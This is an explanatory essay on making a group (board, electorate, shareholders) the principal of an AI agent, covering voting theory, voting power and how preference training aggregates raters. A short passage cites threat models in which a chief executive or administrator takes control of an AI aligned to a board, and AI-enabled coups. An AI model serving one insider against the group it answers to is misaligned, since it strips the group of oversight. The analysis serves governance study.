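# Making a Group the Principal of an AI: Boards, Electorates and Shareholders

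## What it means for a group to instruct an AI

An AI agent is a computer program that takes actions for someone, such as answering mail, disputing a bill, writing software or trading securities. Its principal is the person or body it acts for and takes instructions from. Economists and political scientists used the words "principal" and "agent" long before AI agents existed, for pairs such as shareholders and managers or voters and their representatives. AI safety researchers adopted the terms, usually with one person in mind as the principal. Companies, public bodies and alliances of states may also want AI agents, in which case the principal is a group whose members can disagree about what the agent should do.

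A group instructs an AI by reaching a decision through some procedure, perhaps a vote, and having a particular person pass it on. The people who run the procedure can end up with more say over the AI than the group they serve. Preventing that is a problem for voting theory, company law and cryptography as much as for computer science.

### The principal and its wishes

In *Delegation Success and Policy Failure* (2008), a study of the United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq, Tierney defines delegation as what happens when someone with the authority to make a decision or take an action conditionally designates someone else to do it. The principal must be able, at least in theory, to take the authority back. If it cannot, Tierney calls this abdication instead. In his example, a plumber becomes your agent once you authorize work on your pipes, because the pipes are yours.

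The principal is not always the person the agent is talking to. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes Pine AI, a service that handles phone disputes with companies over its users' bills and subscriptions. The company's representative is the counterparty, and the agent should stay loyal to the user while being polite to the representative. Similarly, a person who types an instruction into a company's AI may be an employee relaying the board's decision, in which case the board is the principal.

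AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI is intent aligned if it is trying to do what you want it to do. An agent that misreads a request and buys the wrong shares is still intent aligned if it was trying to buy the right ones. The definition also assumes that "you" want something in particular. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that calling an AI "aligned" is incomplete without saying for whom. He treats the choice of principals as a separate dimension of alignment, alongside the accuracy of the AI's objective and people's ability to see and check what it does. On his account, an AI could perform almost perfectly, in full view, and still be misaligned because it serves some people at the expense of others.

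For example, a nine-member board uses an AI agent to trade securities and must decide how many million dollars a day the agent may trade without human approval. The members' preferred limits are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10, and each member prefers limits closer to his or her own. Each member has one vote, so five votes make a majority. One member chairs the board and decides what comes to a vote. An operations manager, an employee without a vote, enters the limit in the agent's settings.

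Suppose the agent is now told to do what the board wants. The middle member's figure is 4, the average of the nine is about 4.6, and the point halfway between the extremes is 5. Nobody on the board prefers 4.6 or 5. The agent could defend any of the three figures, and trying its hardest to please the board would not help it choose among them.

In *The Logic of Delegation* (1991), a book on how the US Congress delegates, the political scientists Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins worried that a group acting as principal may be unable to announce a single preference, that its choices may be unstable, and that some of its members may manipulate how it decides. Anesi and Buisseret start from these worries in *The Politics of Collective Principals* (2022), and their mathematical model gives some reason to take the worry about manipulation seriously.

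### Collective and multiple principals

A board is a collective principal, meaning a group that must reach one decision by its own rules before it instructs its agent. Multiple principals are several people or bodies that each instruct the same agent separately. Tierney takes the distinction from Kiewiet and McCubbins and explains it in terms of contracts. A US federal agency has multiple principals, because Congress and the president each have their own contract with it and either can reward or punish it without the other's consent. A collective principal has a single contract with its agent, and no member can rewrite it alone. If the members cannot agree on a change, the existing contract stands.

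The distinction mattered to scholars of international organizations, who had to say whom bodies like the World Bank answer to. *Delegation to International Organizations* (Nielson and Tierney, 2003) applied principal-agent theory to the Bank, taking into account that one agent can have several actors above it and that chains of delegation can be long. *Who delegates?* (Lyne, Nielson and Tierney, 2006) set out alternative models of the principal in development aid. Tierney advises looking at the formal rules. A majority on the World Bank's executive board is a majority of shares, which by his count could mean as few as eight of the 181 states represented there. In the World Health Organization's assembly, it is a simple majority of states, each with one vote. The member states are the principal in both organizations, but different coalitions can give the orders.

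Treating members as separate principals leads to mistakes about who is disobeying whom. Tierney borrows an example from the political scientist David Lake, a liberal Democrat in a heavily Republican congressional district. Lake usually dislikes his representative's votes, but the representative is not shirking when he follows the district's majority. Likewise, the trading agent is not shirking when it applies a limit of 4 and the member who prefers 10 complains that it is too timid.

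Tierney's main case is UNSCOM, the commission of weapons inspectors that the UN Security Council created in 1991. The Council could instruct it only with nine of its fifteen votes and none of the five permanent members opposed. In 1998 Russia and France complained that the inspectors were too aggressive, but complaints from single members were not instructions, and UNSCOM refused to soften its methods until the Council as a whole told it to. The same rule protected UNSCOM when it read its mandate broadly. In 1995 it set up a unit to uncover what Iraq was hiding, and Russia objected, but the Council could not agree to stop it. Disagreement among the members of a collective principal therefore gives the agent, or whoever directs it day to day, room to decide for itself.

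The case also shows that formal rules can be a poor guide to who controls an agent. Tierney reports that credible evidence emerged in 1998 and 1999 that the United States had sent intelligence officers to Iraq with the inspectors, where they planted listening devices. No Council vote authorized this. One member with enough resources used the common agent for its own purposes while the voting rules stayed unchanged. Tierney grants that his method presumes that formal rules work, and that a model built on them will give poor predictions where an organization's staff answer mainly to bribes or outside interests. The rules identify the principal, but one has to look at what people do to learn whether it is in control.

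AI agents can have either sort of principal. The trading agent has a collective one. For multiple principals, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, offer an office assistant that receives two messages at once: the chief executive tells it to halt work on new models and draft a company-wide announcement, and an engineer asks it to continue development and post updates to a personal blog. They describe the agent's task as choosing the action *a* that makes

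w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a)

as large as possible, where U₁(a) is how well the action serves user 1 and w₁ is the priority that someone has assigned to that user. Fixed rules narrow the choice further, for instance that a junior request may not override a conflicting senior one. When Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models on tasks of this kind, even the leading ones often failed to keep their priorities stable once the users' wishes conflicted.

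When an agent takes instructions from individual people in an office, it weighs them itself or by rules someone wrote for it, whereas a board does the weighing by voting before it instructs the agent. The same nine people could be in either position. If every board member could message the trading agent and it acted on each message, the board would have become nine separate principals, and its vote would count for little.

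*MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for AI agents that work together, calls a session "multi-principal" when at least two independent principals each have their own agent and no principal has authority over the others' agents. If Alice's agent and Bob's agent disagree, nobody above them can settle it. This is different from a board acting as a single principal. But *MPAC* also allows a team or an organization to be a principal, so any of the parties could itself be a group that decides by vote.

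### From opinion to action

Suppose the current limit is 3 and the member who prefers 4 wants to raise it. Several people in turn must act on that opinion before it can change what the agent does.

1. **Proposal.** The member asks the chair to put the motion to the board. Whoever decides which options the group votes on, in what order and in what words is the agenda-setter.
2. **Vote.** The members who prefer 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10 are closer to 4 than to 3 and vote in favor. The other four vote against, and the motion carries by five to four.
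3. **Validity.** Someone checks that the vote counts: that enough members took part to meet the quorum (the minimum participation without which a decision is invalid), that they were entitled to vote, and that five votes were enough for a motion of this kind.
4. **Transmission.** The operations manager replaces the 3 in the agent's settings with a 4. Whoever carries out the group's decisions, whether by entering the instruction, holding the passwords or keys, or running or retraining the system, is the administrator.
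5. **Reading.** The agent applies the limit to cases the board never discussed. It has to settle, for example, whether buying and then selling the same 2 million dollars of shares uses up 2 million of the day's limit or 4, and in which time zone the day begins.
6. **Default.** If any earlier step fails and no valid result comes out, something still has to govern the agent. Here the old limit of 3 stays in force, since it is a standing instruction, one that governs the AI's conduct until the group replaces it. Another board might provide that a limit lapses to zero unless the members renew it.

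The default is last in the list, but it affects the vote from the start because members compare a motion with what they will get if it fails. If the limit in force had been zero, the member who prefers 3 would also have voted for 4. Developers can also turn many opinions into one instruction without a vote by training a model on the preferences of many people, which makes several of these steps part of the training design.

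### Collapse, and a test for it

Collapse happens when effective control passes from the group to an agenda-setter or administrator while the group's formal procedures continue. The board still meets and records votes, but the agent does what one person wants.

The group's wishes can be lost at the first step, when the chair decides what goes to a vote. Suppose the current limit is 10, which the chair prefers, while every other member would rather have 8. If the chair never puts the question to a vote, the limit stays at 10. The group's wishes can also be lost at the fourth step, when someone enters the instruction, if the board votes for 4 and the operations manager enters 8. The agent may then be perfectly intent aligned with the manager but not with the board.

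Forethought, a research organization, describes the administrator's route at a much larger scale in *AGI and World Government* (2026). The note considers a company that builds artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and aligns it to the company's governing bodies rather than to the chief executive. The chief executive might still outwit the board and the largest shareholders, collude with them, or start ignoring their demands once the AI is powerful enough. The note is marked as work in progress and offers no cases, so it shows at most that this is possible.

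Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives the more general reason to worry. Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. An AI workforce loyal to one person would remove that check. The paper is about armies and governments, and about AI systems far more capable than those of 2025, but a milder form of the problem already applies to the board. A human trader who had heard that the board voted for a limit of 4 might question an instruction to trade up to 8, but an AI agent whose only evidence of the board's decision is a number in a settings file has no way to notice the discrepancy.

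A group can also vote its way into collapse. In Anesi and Buisseret's model, a group makes repeated joint offers to an agent, who may refuse them and who alone knows how costly accepting would be. Before each offer, the members may change their decision rules, using the rules then in force. In every equilibrium, one member almost surely ends up always getting her way. Some members want an agreement immediately but lack the votes for an offer generous enough that the agent is certain to accept. A wavering member would rather hold out for a less generous offer, but would support this one if she could count on controlling later offers. So the eager members give her control. She may become an open dictator, or majority voting may continue while control of the agenda ensures that she always wins. The second case is collapse in the sense used here. The result depends on members who care a good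 deal about the short run and on an agent that bargains, which the trading agent does not do. Even without bargaining, it seems that a group can hand control to one person through votes that follow its rules, for reasons that look sensible at the time.

The minutes cannot settle who is in charge, because a group can still formally make decisions that one person controls. The test is whether a majority of the members could change what the AI does even if the person who frames the choices or carries them out objected, how soon they could do it, and what they would have to spend or give up.

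The test requires the change to reach the AI's conduct, so a resolution that nobody enters in the settings does not count. Time matters because the agent keeps trading while the group waits. If only the chair can call a meeting before the annual one, a majority that wants to cut the limit from 10 million dollars to 4 million may have to wait a year. Over 250 trading days, the agent could make up to 1.5 billion dollars of trades that the majority wanted a person to look at first. It also matters what the group must give up to make the change. Five members who can tell a second employee to enter the number are in a much better position than five who would have to dismiss the only engineer who understands the system.

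The test concerns what would happen in a disagreement, so a long record of agreement is weak evidence. A chair who has won every vote may control the board or may merely agree with it. A blocked majority is not always a sign of collapse either. If the members have adopted a rule that raising the limit takes seven votes, that rule will stop five of them from raising it, whoever is in the chair. On this board a majority of members is also a majority of votes, but where votes follow shares the two can differ, and a body of shareholders might pass the test by one count and fail it by the other.

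## Voting on an instruction

The question of whether a majority could change what the AI does assumes that a majority wants something in particular. With two options it always does, apart from ties. With three or more, each option may lose a majority vote against some other, even if every member has clear preferences. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' votes and preferences into one decision, covers when this happens and what a group can do about it.

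### Two options

The motion to raise the trading limit from 3 to 4 passed by five votes to four. In 1952, the mathematician Kenneth May gave a precise argument for settling such matters by majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists the four conditions he placed on a voting rule. The rule must give a result, possibly a tie, for every combination of votes (universal domain). It must treat members alike, so the result stays the same if two of them swap ballots (anonymity). It must treat the options alike, so the result reverses if everyone switches sides (neutrality). And if members switch to an option that was already winning or tied, that option must win (positive responsiveness). May proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions.

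The proof is short for a board of nine. Because members count alike, only the number of votes for 4 matters. Suppose that under some rule 4 failed to win with five votes against four. Because options count alike, 4 would then win or tie with only four votes. If one member then switched to 4, giving it five votes, it would have to win by positive responsiveness, which contradicts the assumption. So five votes are enough, and any larger number is too, since extra votes never hurt.

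A group can have good reasons to give up one of the conditions. If raising the trading limit takes seven votes and lowering it takes five, the rule favors lower limits and so breaks neutrality, much as the presumption of innocence does in a jury trial. This bias seems easy to defend for an agent that trades without human approval. If any change in either direction takes seven votes, the rule breaks positive responsiveness, because a sixth vote for an option makes no difference.

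Some questions before a board also have a right answer, such as whether the agent's software contains a particular flaw. Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French thinker who founded much of this field, offered a different defense of majority voting for these questions. If each of nine members has a 60 percent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 73 percent of the time, and the figure approaches 100 percent as the group grows. But independence is hard to achieve. If all nine members rely on the operations manager's briefing, the manager influences the vote without casting one, and the majority is no more reliable than the manager.

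### Options on a line

The limit could be any figure on a line from low to high. If the board votes between 4 and a lower figure, the five members who prefer 4 or more will choose 4, and if it votes between 4 and a higher figure, the five who prefer 4 or less will do the same. So 4 beats every other figure, including the average and the halfway point. This makes it a Condorcet winner, an option that beats or ties every other option one-on-one.

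The Scottish economist Duncan Black proved the general result in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line so that each voter has a favorite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, the favorite of the median voter, the one in the middle, is a Condorcet winner. This gives the trading agent a reason to read "what the board wants" as 4, provided that the board decides by majority. This reading does not depend on how strongly anyone feels. If the member who prefers 10 came to prefer 100, the answer would still be 4.

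The board can reach this limit without a series of votes if each member writes down a figure and the median becomes the limit. Using the average would encourage members to exaggerate. The member who prefers 10 could write 59 and raise the average from about 4.6 to exactly 10. With the median, no member gains by lying. Writing 59 instead of 10 would leave it unchanged, and a member who prefers 3 could move it only by writing a figure above 4, which would move it further from 3.

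A board with an even number of members can tie between two middle figures. If the member who prefers 10 resigns, the remaining eight split four to four between 3 and 4. The board could then add a permanent extra ballot at a fixed figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) credits this "phantom" voter to the economist Hervé Moulin, who used it in 1980 to describe a class of voting rules under which no voter gains by lying. A phantom ballot of 0 makes the limit 3 and one of 10 makes it 4, so whoever sets the phantom ballot decides ties like this.

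Preferences are not always single-peaked. A member might think that supervising the agent costs so much that it should trade either 10 million dollars a day or nothing, which makes 4 million one of the worst choices. One such member may not prevent a Condorcet winner, but several can. Instructions that cover two matters at once, such as how much the agent may trade and how much of that may be in foreign shares, usually do not fit on one line, and a Condorcet winner is then unusual. Some political scientists argue that discussion helps because it leads people to see a question along one shared dimension, even when they still disagree. Experiments that recorded people's preferences before and after deliberation are consistent with this idea, though the evidence is still thin.

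### A cycle

Suppose the board must tell the agent what to do when markets fall sharply. Under option A the agent stops trading and holds what it has, under B it keeps trading as usual, and under C it sells everything. The nine members form three blocs of three.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Each of these views is understandable. The members who put A first dislike selling into a falling market. Those who put B first want the agent to keep trading, and would rather sell everything than hold shares it cannot trade. Those who put C first want to sell everything and, if they can't, would rather the agent stopped trading than continued.

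A beats B by six to three, because only the members who put B first prefer B to A. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. Each option loses to another, so there is no Condorcet winner. If A is in force, six members would vote to replace it with C, then six to replace C with B, and then six to replace B with A.

This board passes the test for control because a majority can always change what the AI does, but the next vote overturns every instruction. An agent told to do what the majority wants therefore has no definite goal. Whoever sets the order of the votes and decides when voting stops has a great deal of power over the result.

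How often cycles occur depends on how varied the members' views are. Three voters can rank three options in 216 combinations, and 12 of those, about 6 percent, produce a cycle. If all rankings are equally likely, the share grows with the number of voters and options. But real opinions are not spread evenly, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even small systematic departures from an even spread can make cycles much rarer.

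### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps some cleverer rule could turn the three blocs' rankings into a sensible order. The American economist Kenneth Arrow considered every procedure that takes the members' rankings and produces a ranking for the group. He asked for five things:

- The procedure works whatever rankings the members turn out to have (universal domain).
- The result is always a proper ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle (ordering).
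- If every member prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher too (the weak Pareto principle).
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two, and not on what they think of a third (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- There is no member whose preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want (non-dictatorship).

Arrow proved in 1951 that when a group of two or more people faces more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions. Voting on the options in pairs meets every condition except ordering.

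The theorem covers any method of combining rankings, including an AI that collects the members' rankings and works out a group ranking itself. For some possible set of rankings, the AI will have to produce a cycle, override a unanimous preference, let opinions about a third option affect the comparison of two others, follow one member, or give no answer. A designer can decide which of these to accept, but making the model more capable does not remove the choice. A full ranking would be useful to an agent. If an exchange suspended trading and the agent could not sell, it could act on the board's next preference without a meeting.

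The theorem does not rule out a group instructing an AI. It does not apply to a choice between two options, or when the members' preferences are single-peaked. Nor does it imply that every group has a hidden dictator, since a group can give up one of the other conditions instead.

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that Arrow had shown government by the will of the people to be incoherent. His critics reply that Arrow's conditions are too strict a test for a voting procedure. Riker's view fits the vote on falling markets, where there is no majority will for the agent to discover, but not the vote on the limit, where 4 wins in whatever order the board compares the figures, as long as 4 is among them.

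### Tactical votes

Most familiar voting rules for three or more options violate the independence condition. Under plurality voting, each member votes for one option, and the option with the most votes wins. Suppose four members rank A, B, C, three rank B, C, A, and two rank C, B, A. A wins with four votes, although five of the nine members rank it last. The two members who rank C first could have prevented this by voting for B, which would then have won with five votes.

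The Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, uses each member's whole ranking. With four options, a member's first choice gets four points, the second three, the third two and the last one. Suppose three members rank A, B, C, D and the other six rank B, A, C, D. B wins with 33 points to A's 30. But if the three who prefer A pretend that B is their last choice, B drops to 27 points and A wins, although six of the nine members prefer B. The trick fails if the six anticipate it and put A last in return. When critics raised this problem, Borda is said to have replied that he had intended his method for honest people. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual way of training a language model on many people's preferences also amounts, under idealized conditions, to a Borda count.

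The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that under any rule for ranked ballots, some voter can sometimes do better by misreporting his or her ranking, unless one voter is a dictator. Their theorem applies when voters may have any rankings, at least three options can win, and the rule always picks one winner without using chance.

Gibbard also proved a broader version that covers processes without ranked ballots. If a process has at least three possible outcomes, uses no chance and has no dictator, then the best thing for someone to say will sometimes depend on what the others say. This applies to an AI that interviews each board member and then chooses an option for the whole board, provided the process involves no randomness. An agent that treats ballots or interviews as evidence of what the members privately want may therefore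 mistake tactical answers for sincere ones. It seems safer for the agent to carry out the result of a vote than to infer the preferences behind it.

The theorem does not show that members will vote tactically, or that they will succeed if they try. They need a fair idea of how the others will vote to do it well. Members have no reason to misreport their preferences in a majority vote between two options, or under the median rule when preferences are single-peaked.

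### Voting on reasons

Majority rule can also fail when every question has a yes-or-no answer, if the answers are logically connected. Suppose the limit is 4. The board's policy is to raise it to 6 if the agent's software has passed a sound audit and the company's reserves are adequate, and otherwise to leave it at 4. All nine members accept the policy, but they disagree about whether both conditions are met.

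| Members | Sound audit? | Adequate reserves? | Raise the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Result | Yes, 6 to 3 | Yes, 6 to 3 | No, 6 to 3 |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the board's contradict each other. If the agent receives all three results as standing instructions, it must treat the audit as sound and the reserves as adequate, which means a limit of 6 under the policy, but it must also keep the limit at 4. The agent could cite majority votes to support either figure.

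Legal scholars found this problem in courts with several judges. In their example, a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts only the contract, another accepts only the breach, and a third accepts both. Most of the judges therefore find a contract and most find a breach, but most also find the defendant not liable. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls the general problem the discursive dilemma and points out that the votes need not happen on the same day. In its example, a political party votes in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defense, and in September on whether to cut other spending. The same problem can arise for an AI with standing instructions. A board might approve the audit and the reserves in different months, and by the time it votes against raising the limit, nobody may remember that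 the agent still holds the results of the earlier votes.

The board could let the votes on the conditions settle the matter, in which case the limit rises to 6. The agent then has a consistent set of reasons that it can apply to new cases. But suppose the policy had a third condition, that the agent has a good trading record, and each bloc doubted a different condition. Each condition would still carry by six to three, so the limit would rise even though all nine members opposed it. List and Pettit give an example with the same structure, in which workers vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment.

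Voting on the conditions also gives members a reason to vote tactically. In the original example, three members oppose the rise because they think the reserves are inadequate, though they think the audit is sound. If two of them voted against both conditions, the audit condition would fail five to four and the rise would be rejected, as they wanted.

Alternatively, the board could vote only on whether to raise the limit, and the limit would stay at 4. The majority then gets what it wants on the question that matters most, but the agent learns nothing it can use when a similar question comes up, such as whether a smaller rise to 5 would be acceptable. This seems the better choice for a limit that the agent simply applies. Voting on the conditions is worthwhile when the agent has to decide cases the board will never see. But somebody has to choose which questions count as conditions, and that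 choice can decide the result.

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. They considered a group of two or more people judging at least two separate claims, and also whether both are true. They looked for a procedure that accepts any consistent set of judgments from each member, treats all members alike, and treats all claims alike, so that two claims with the same supporters get the same answer. No such procedure always produces group judgments that are complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them.

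Majority voting still gives consistent results if the members can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all at one end and those who say no are all at the other. The group then adopts the consistent views of its median member. The group can also appoint someone to decide whenever its majority votes contradict each other, subject to appeal. On the trading board this would probably be the chair. If the board appoints nobody, the operations manager or the agent will end up deciding.

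Another way is to require more votes. With three connected questions, the group's answers cannot contradict each other if each needs more than two-thirds of the members, which means at least seven of nine, and each member's own answers are consistent. At most two members could disagree with each answer, so at least three would agree with all of them. If the answers were contradictory, those three would be contradicting themselves. The drawback is that the group often decides nothing. None of the three results above reaches seven votes, so the board would have no view on the audit, the reserves or the rise.

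### Weighted votes

Shareholders usually vote by shares. A weighted majority rule multiplies each vote by the holder's weight before adding them up, which breaks May's anonymity condition. Weighting has a good argument behind it when some people have more to lose. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that total benefit is greatest when each person's weight is proportional to their stake in the decision. Someone who owns half of a company, for example, bears half of the agent's trading losses.

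However, power over the result need not be proportional to votes. Lionel Penrose devised a measure of voting power in 1946 that is now named after John Banzhaf, who arrived at it later. The calculation starts with a list of every combination of voters that could pass a motion. A voter is critical to a combination if the others in it could not pass the motion. Each voter's power is the number of combinations to which the voter is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all voters.

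Suppose the shareholders, rather than the board, set the agent's limit, and a founder owns 52 percent of the shares while two funds own 24 percent each. Under simple majority, the founder can pass a motion alone, with either fund, or with both, and is critical in all four cases. The funds are never critical, so the founder has all the power even though the funds hold 48 percent of the votes.

| Founder and two funds own | Votes needed | Founder's power | Each fund's power |
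|---|---|---|---|
| 52%, 24%, 24% | More than half | 100% | 0% |
| 48%, 26%, 26% | More than half | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 52%, 24%, 24% | Two-thirds | 60% | 20% |

If the founder sells four percentage points, any two of the three shareholders can pass a motion, and the founder has no more power than a fund with 26 percent. If the founder keeps 52 percent but the company requires two-thirds of the votes, the founder needs one of the funds to pass a motion. The founder can still block any motion, so their share of power under the measure is 60 percent.

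In the first case, the AI's principal is formally all of the shareholders, but its instructions come from the founder alone. The shareholders pass the test for control if it counts shares but fail it if it counts members, because the two funds together cannot change the result of a vote. This arrangement is not collapse if the shareholders knowingly accepted the rule and the founder's control comes only from his or her votes. But an AI aligned with "the shareholders" would behave just like one aligned with the founder.

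The measure assumes that every combination of voters is equally likely to form. If one fund always voted with the founder in the second case, the other fund would have no real power, though the measure would still assign it a third. The measure also takes the motion as given, so it does not count the power to choose what is put to a vote.

### Ways around the impossibility results

The simplest solution is to restrict the options. A board that votes only between two options, or only on a number along a scale, avoids cycles and gives its members no reason to lie about their preferences. But somebody has to choose the two options or the scale. The board could also vote on each of the agent's settings separately and take the median for each. This works well if members' views on one setting do not depend on the others, but it can produce a combination that most of them dislike.

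Another way to avoid the problem in Arrow's theorem is to collect more information from members than a ranking contains. They might grade each option as good, acceptable, poor or terrible, and the option with the highest median grade would win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that, with an odd number of voters, this method satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Late in life, Arrow accepted that grading opened a possibility his theorem had left out.

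Here is how the three blocs might grade the options for a falling market, with the same preferences as before.

| Members | A (stop) | B (carry on) | C (sell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Good | Acceptable | Poor |
| 3 | Terrible | Good | Poor |
| 3 | Poor | Terrible | Good |
| Median | Poor | Acceptable | Poor |

B wins, and the agent has a clear instruction. But six members still prefer A to B, so a majority would overturn the result in a vote between the two. Members can also grade tactically. Those who put C first prefer A to B, and they could make A win by raising their grade for it from poor to good. The method also depends on the members meaning the same thing by "acceptable". If their standards may differ widely, a result closely related to Arrow's impossibility theorem applies again.

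Approval voting is a simpler version in which members mark every option they can accept. Suppose the members who put A first also approve of B, and the others approve only of their first choice. B wins with six approvals. If the members who put C first decide that A is also acceptable, A and B tie, even though nobody's ranking has changed.

Adding up the strength of the members' preferences goes further, but it works only if we can compare how strongly different people feel. The weighted sum that Yang and colleagues proposed for an AI with several users assumes that such comparisons are possible. Whoever sets the scale and the weights makes the comparisons, even if the AI does the adding.

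A group can also remove the incentive to vote dishonestly by using a random ballot, in which each member writes down a choice and someone draws one ballot to decide the matter. Honesty is always best because a ballot counts only if it is drawn, and then it alone determines the outcome. Gibbard later showed that, with three or more options, the only rules using chance that always reward honesty and never choose an option everyone ranks below another are those that draw a single voter to decide, though the voters need not have equal chances.

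The random ballot looks fair for the three blocs, since A, B and C each have a one-third chance, but it looks reckless for the trading limit. Each of the nine figures has a one-in-nine chance of being drawn, so the agent has a one-in-three chance of getting a limit of 7 or more, although a majority prefers 4 to any of those figures. Five members who agree completely get their way only five times in nine, so a majority cannot count on changing what the AI does, even if no chair or manager stands in its way. The members must also trust whoever draws the ballot, because a person who can rig the draw can choose the instruction.

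## Training an AI on many people's preferences

A board can vote on a single number such as a trading limit. But an agent also chooses how to word each message to a broker and which of two similar orders to place first, and it makes too many such choices in a day for the board to vote on them. Developers of language models have the same difficulty. They usually deal with it by collecting people's judgments of examples and training the system to behave accordingly. The group's preferences then become part of the system, and nobody has to pass on an instruction. People judge the examples differently, though, and the training settles their disagreements by what amounts to a voting rule.

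### How preference training works

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has four steps.

1. A language model produces several responses to the same prompt.
2. A rater looks at two of them and marks the better one. Many raters do this for many prompts.
3. Developers fit a reward model, a second program that gives every response a score. They usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. A response that scores one point higher, for example, should win about 73 percent of comparisons.
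4. Developers train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behavior.

The third step treats disagreement as noise, as if all raters used the same scale and sometimes misread it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters disagree for a reason missing from the data, such as their income or their idea of a good answer, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count. An option's Borda score here is the average chance that a rater prefers it to another option.

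Halpern and colleagues give a short proof in their survey. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each option's predicted overall win rate equals its win rate in the data. An option's predicted win rate rises with its score, so the option that wins more often must have the higher score. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each option any score.

### A majority that loses

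Suppose that instead of voting on what its agent should do when markets fall sharply, the board trains the agent on its members' preferences. The options are again to stop trading (A), carry on as usual (B) or sell everything (C), but this time the majority preferences don't form a cycle. Five members rank the options A, B, C and four rank them B, C, A. Each member compares every pair of options.

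| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (stop) | – | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 56% |
| B (carry on) | 4 of 9 | – | 9 of 9 | 72% |
| C (sell) | 4 of 9 | 0 of 9 | – | 22% |

In a vote, A would beat each of the others by five to four, but training favors B. The best-fitting scores are about 0.5 for B, 0 for A and −1 for C, which imply that only 38 percent of members prefer A to B, when 56 percent do. A single scale can't fit all three comparisons, and the unanimous preference for B over C pulls B's score up.

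This is not obviously a bad result, since no member ranks B last and four rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as one that rewards broad acceptability, though its critics complain that it favors bland options over distinctive ones. Still, a majority of five members wanted A and did not get it. They could have got it by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, in which case A would have scored 56 percent, C 50 percent and B 44 percent.

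The developers who run the training can also change the result without changing anyone's answers. If they leave C out of the comparisons, A wins by five to four. If they include C and draw the options at random, A gets the highest score when C makes up less than a ninth of the options drawn, and B does when C makes up more. A program that generates ten paraphrases of C, "sell everything", therefore helps B, which all nine members prefer to C, even though nobody has changed their mind about A. Halpern and colleagues call this a failure of clone robustness. They report a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but somebody has to decide which responses count as near-duplicates.

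Developers often replace the raters' answers to each pair with the majority's answer before they fit the scores. According to the survey, this turns the Borda rule into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. A wins two and B wins one, so the agent would learn to stop trading, which is what the majority wants but not what the Borda rule would choose.

The strength of the training in the last step also matters, because strong training can turn a modest difference in scores into a near-certain choice. If the model starts out equally likely to choose any of the three options, gentle training on the scores above leaves it choosing B about 55 percent of the time and A about 33 percent. Training ten times as strong raises B's share to more than 99 percent.

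If the members formed three equal blocs whose preferences made a cycle, as in the earlier vote on falling markets, each option would win half of its comparisons and all three would get the same score. Training would then leave the model's original tendencies unchanged, so whoever built the original model would have decided the outcome. Halpern and colleagues describe an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use scores and instead looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat on average. In the cycle, the agent would choose each option a third of the time, much as a random ballot would. In the example with five members against four, it would always choose A, because an option that beats every other option gets all the weight.

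A majority that dislikes the result of preference training needs new comparisons and someone to retrain the model, so voting again isn't enough. The raters are often hired workers rather than members of the group. An exception is Botto, an AI artist whose token holders influence its later training by voting on its images.

### What comparisons leave out

A comparison records which option a rater prefers but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. If 80 percent of users lose one point of satisfaction when the chatbot mentions the grant and the other 20 percent gain ten, mentioning it raises average satisfaction by 1.2 points. But users prefer the answer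 without it in 80 percent of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

Majority voting also ignores how strongly people feel. This can be useful because, as the paper points out, a system that served whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous. But the company can't reliably account for intensity even if it wants to. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method using only comparisons can always rank the options by average satisfaction, however many comparisons it has. If each rater makes only one comparison, the data can't even distinguish a group that is indifferent between two options from one that is bitterly split. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each rater can be enough to do so, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary.

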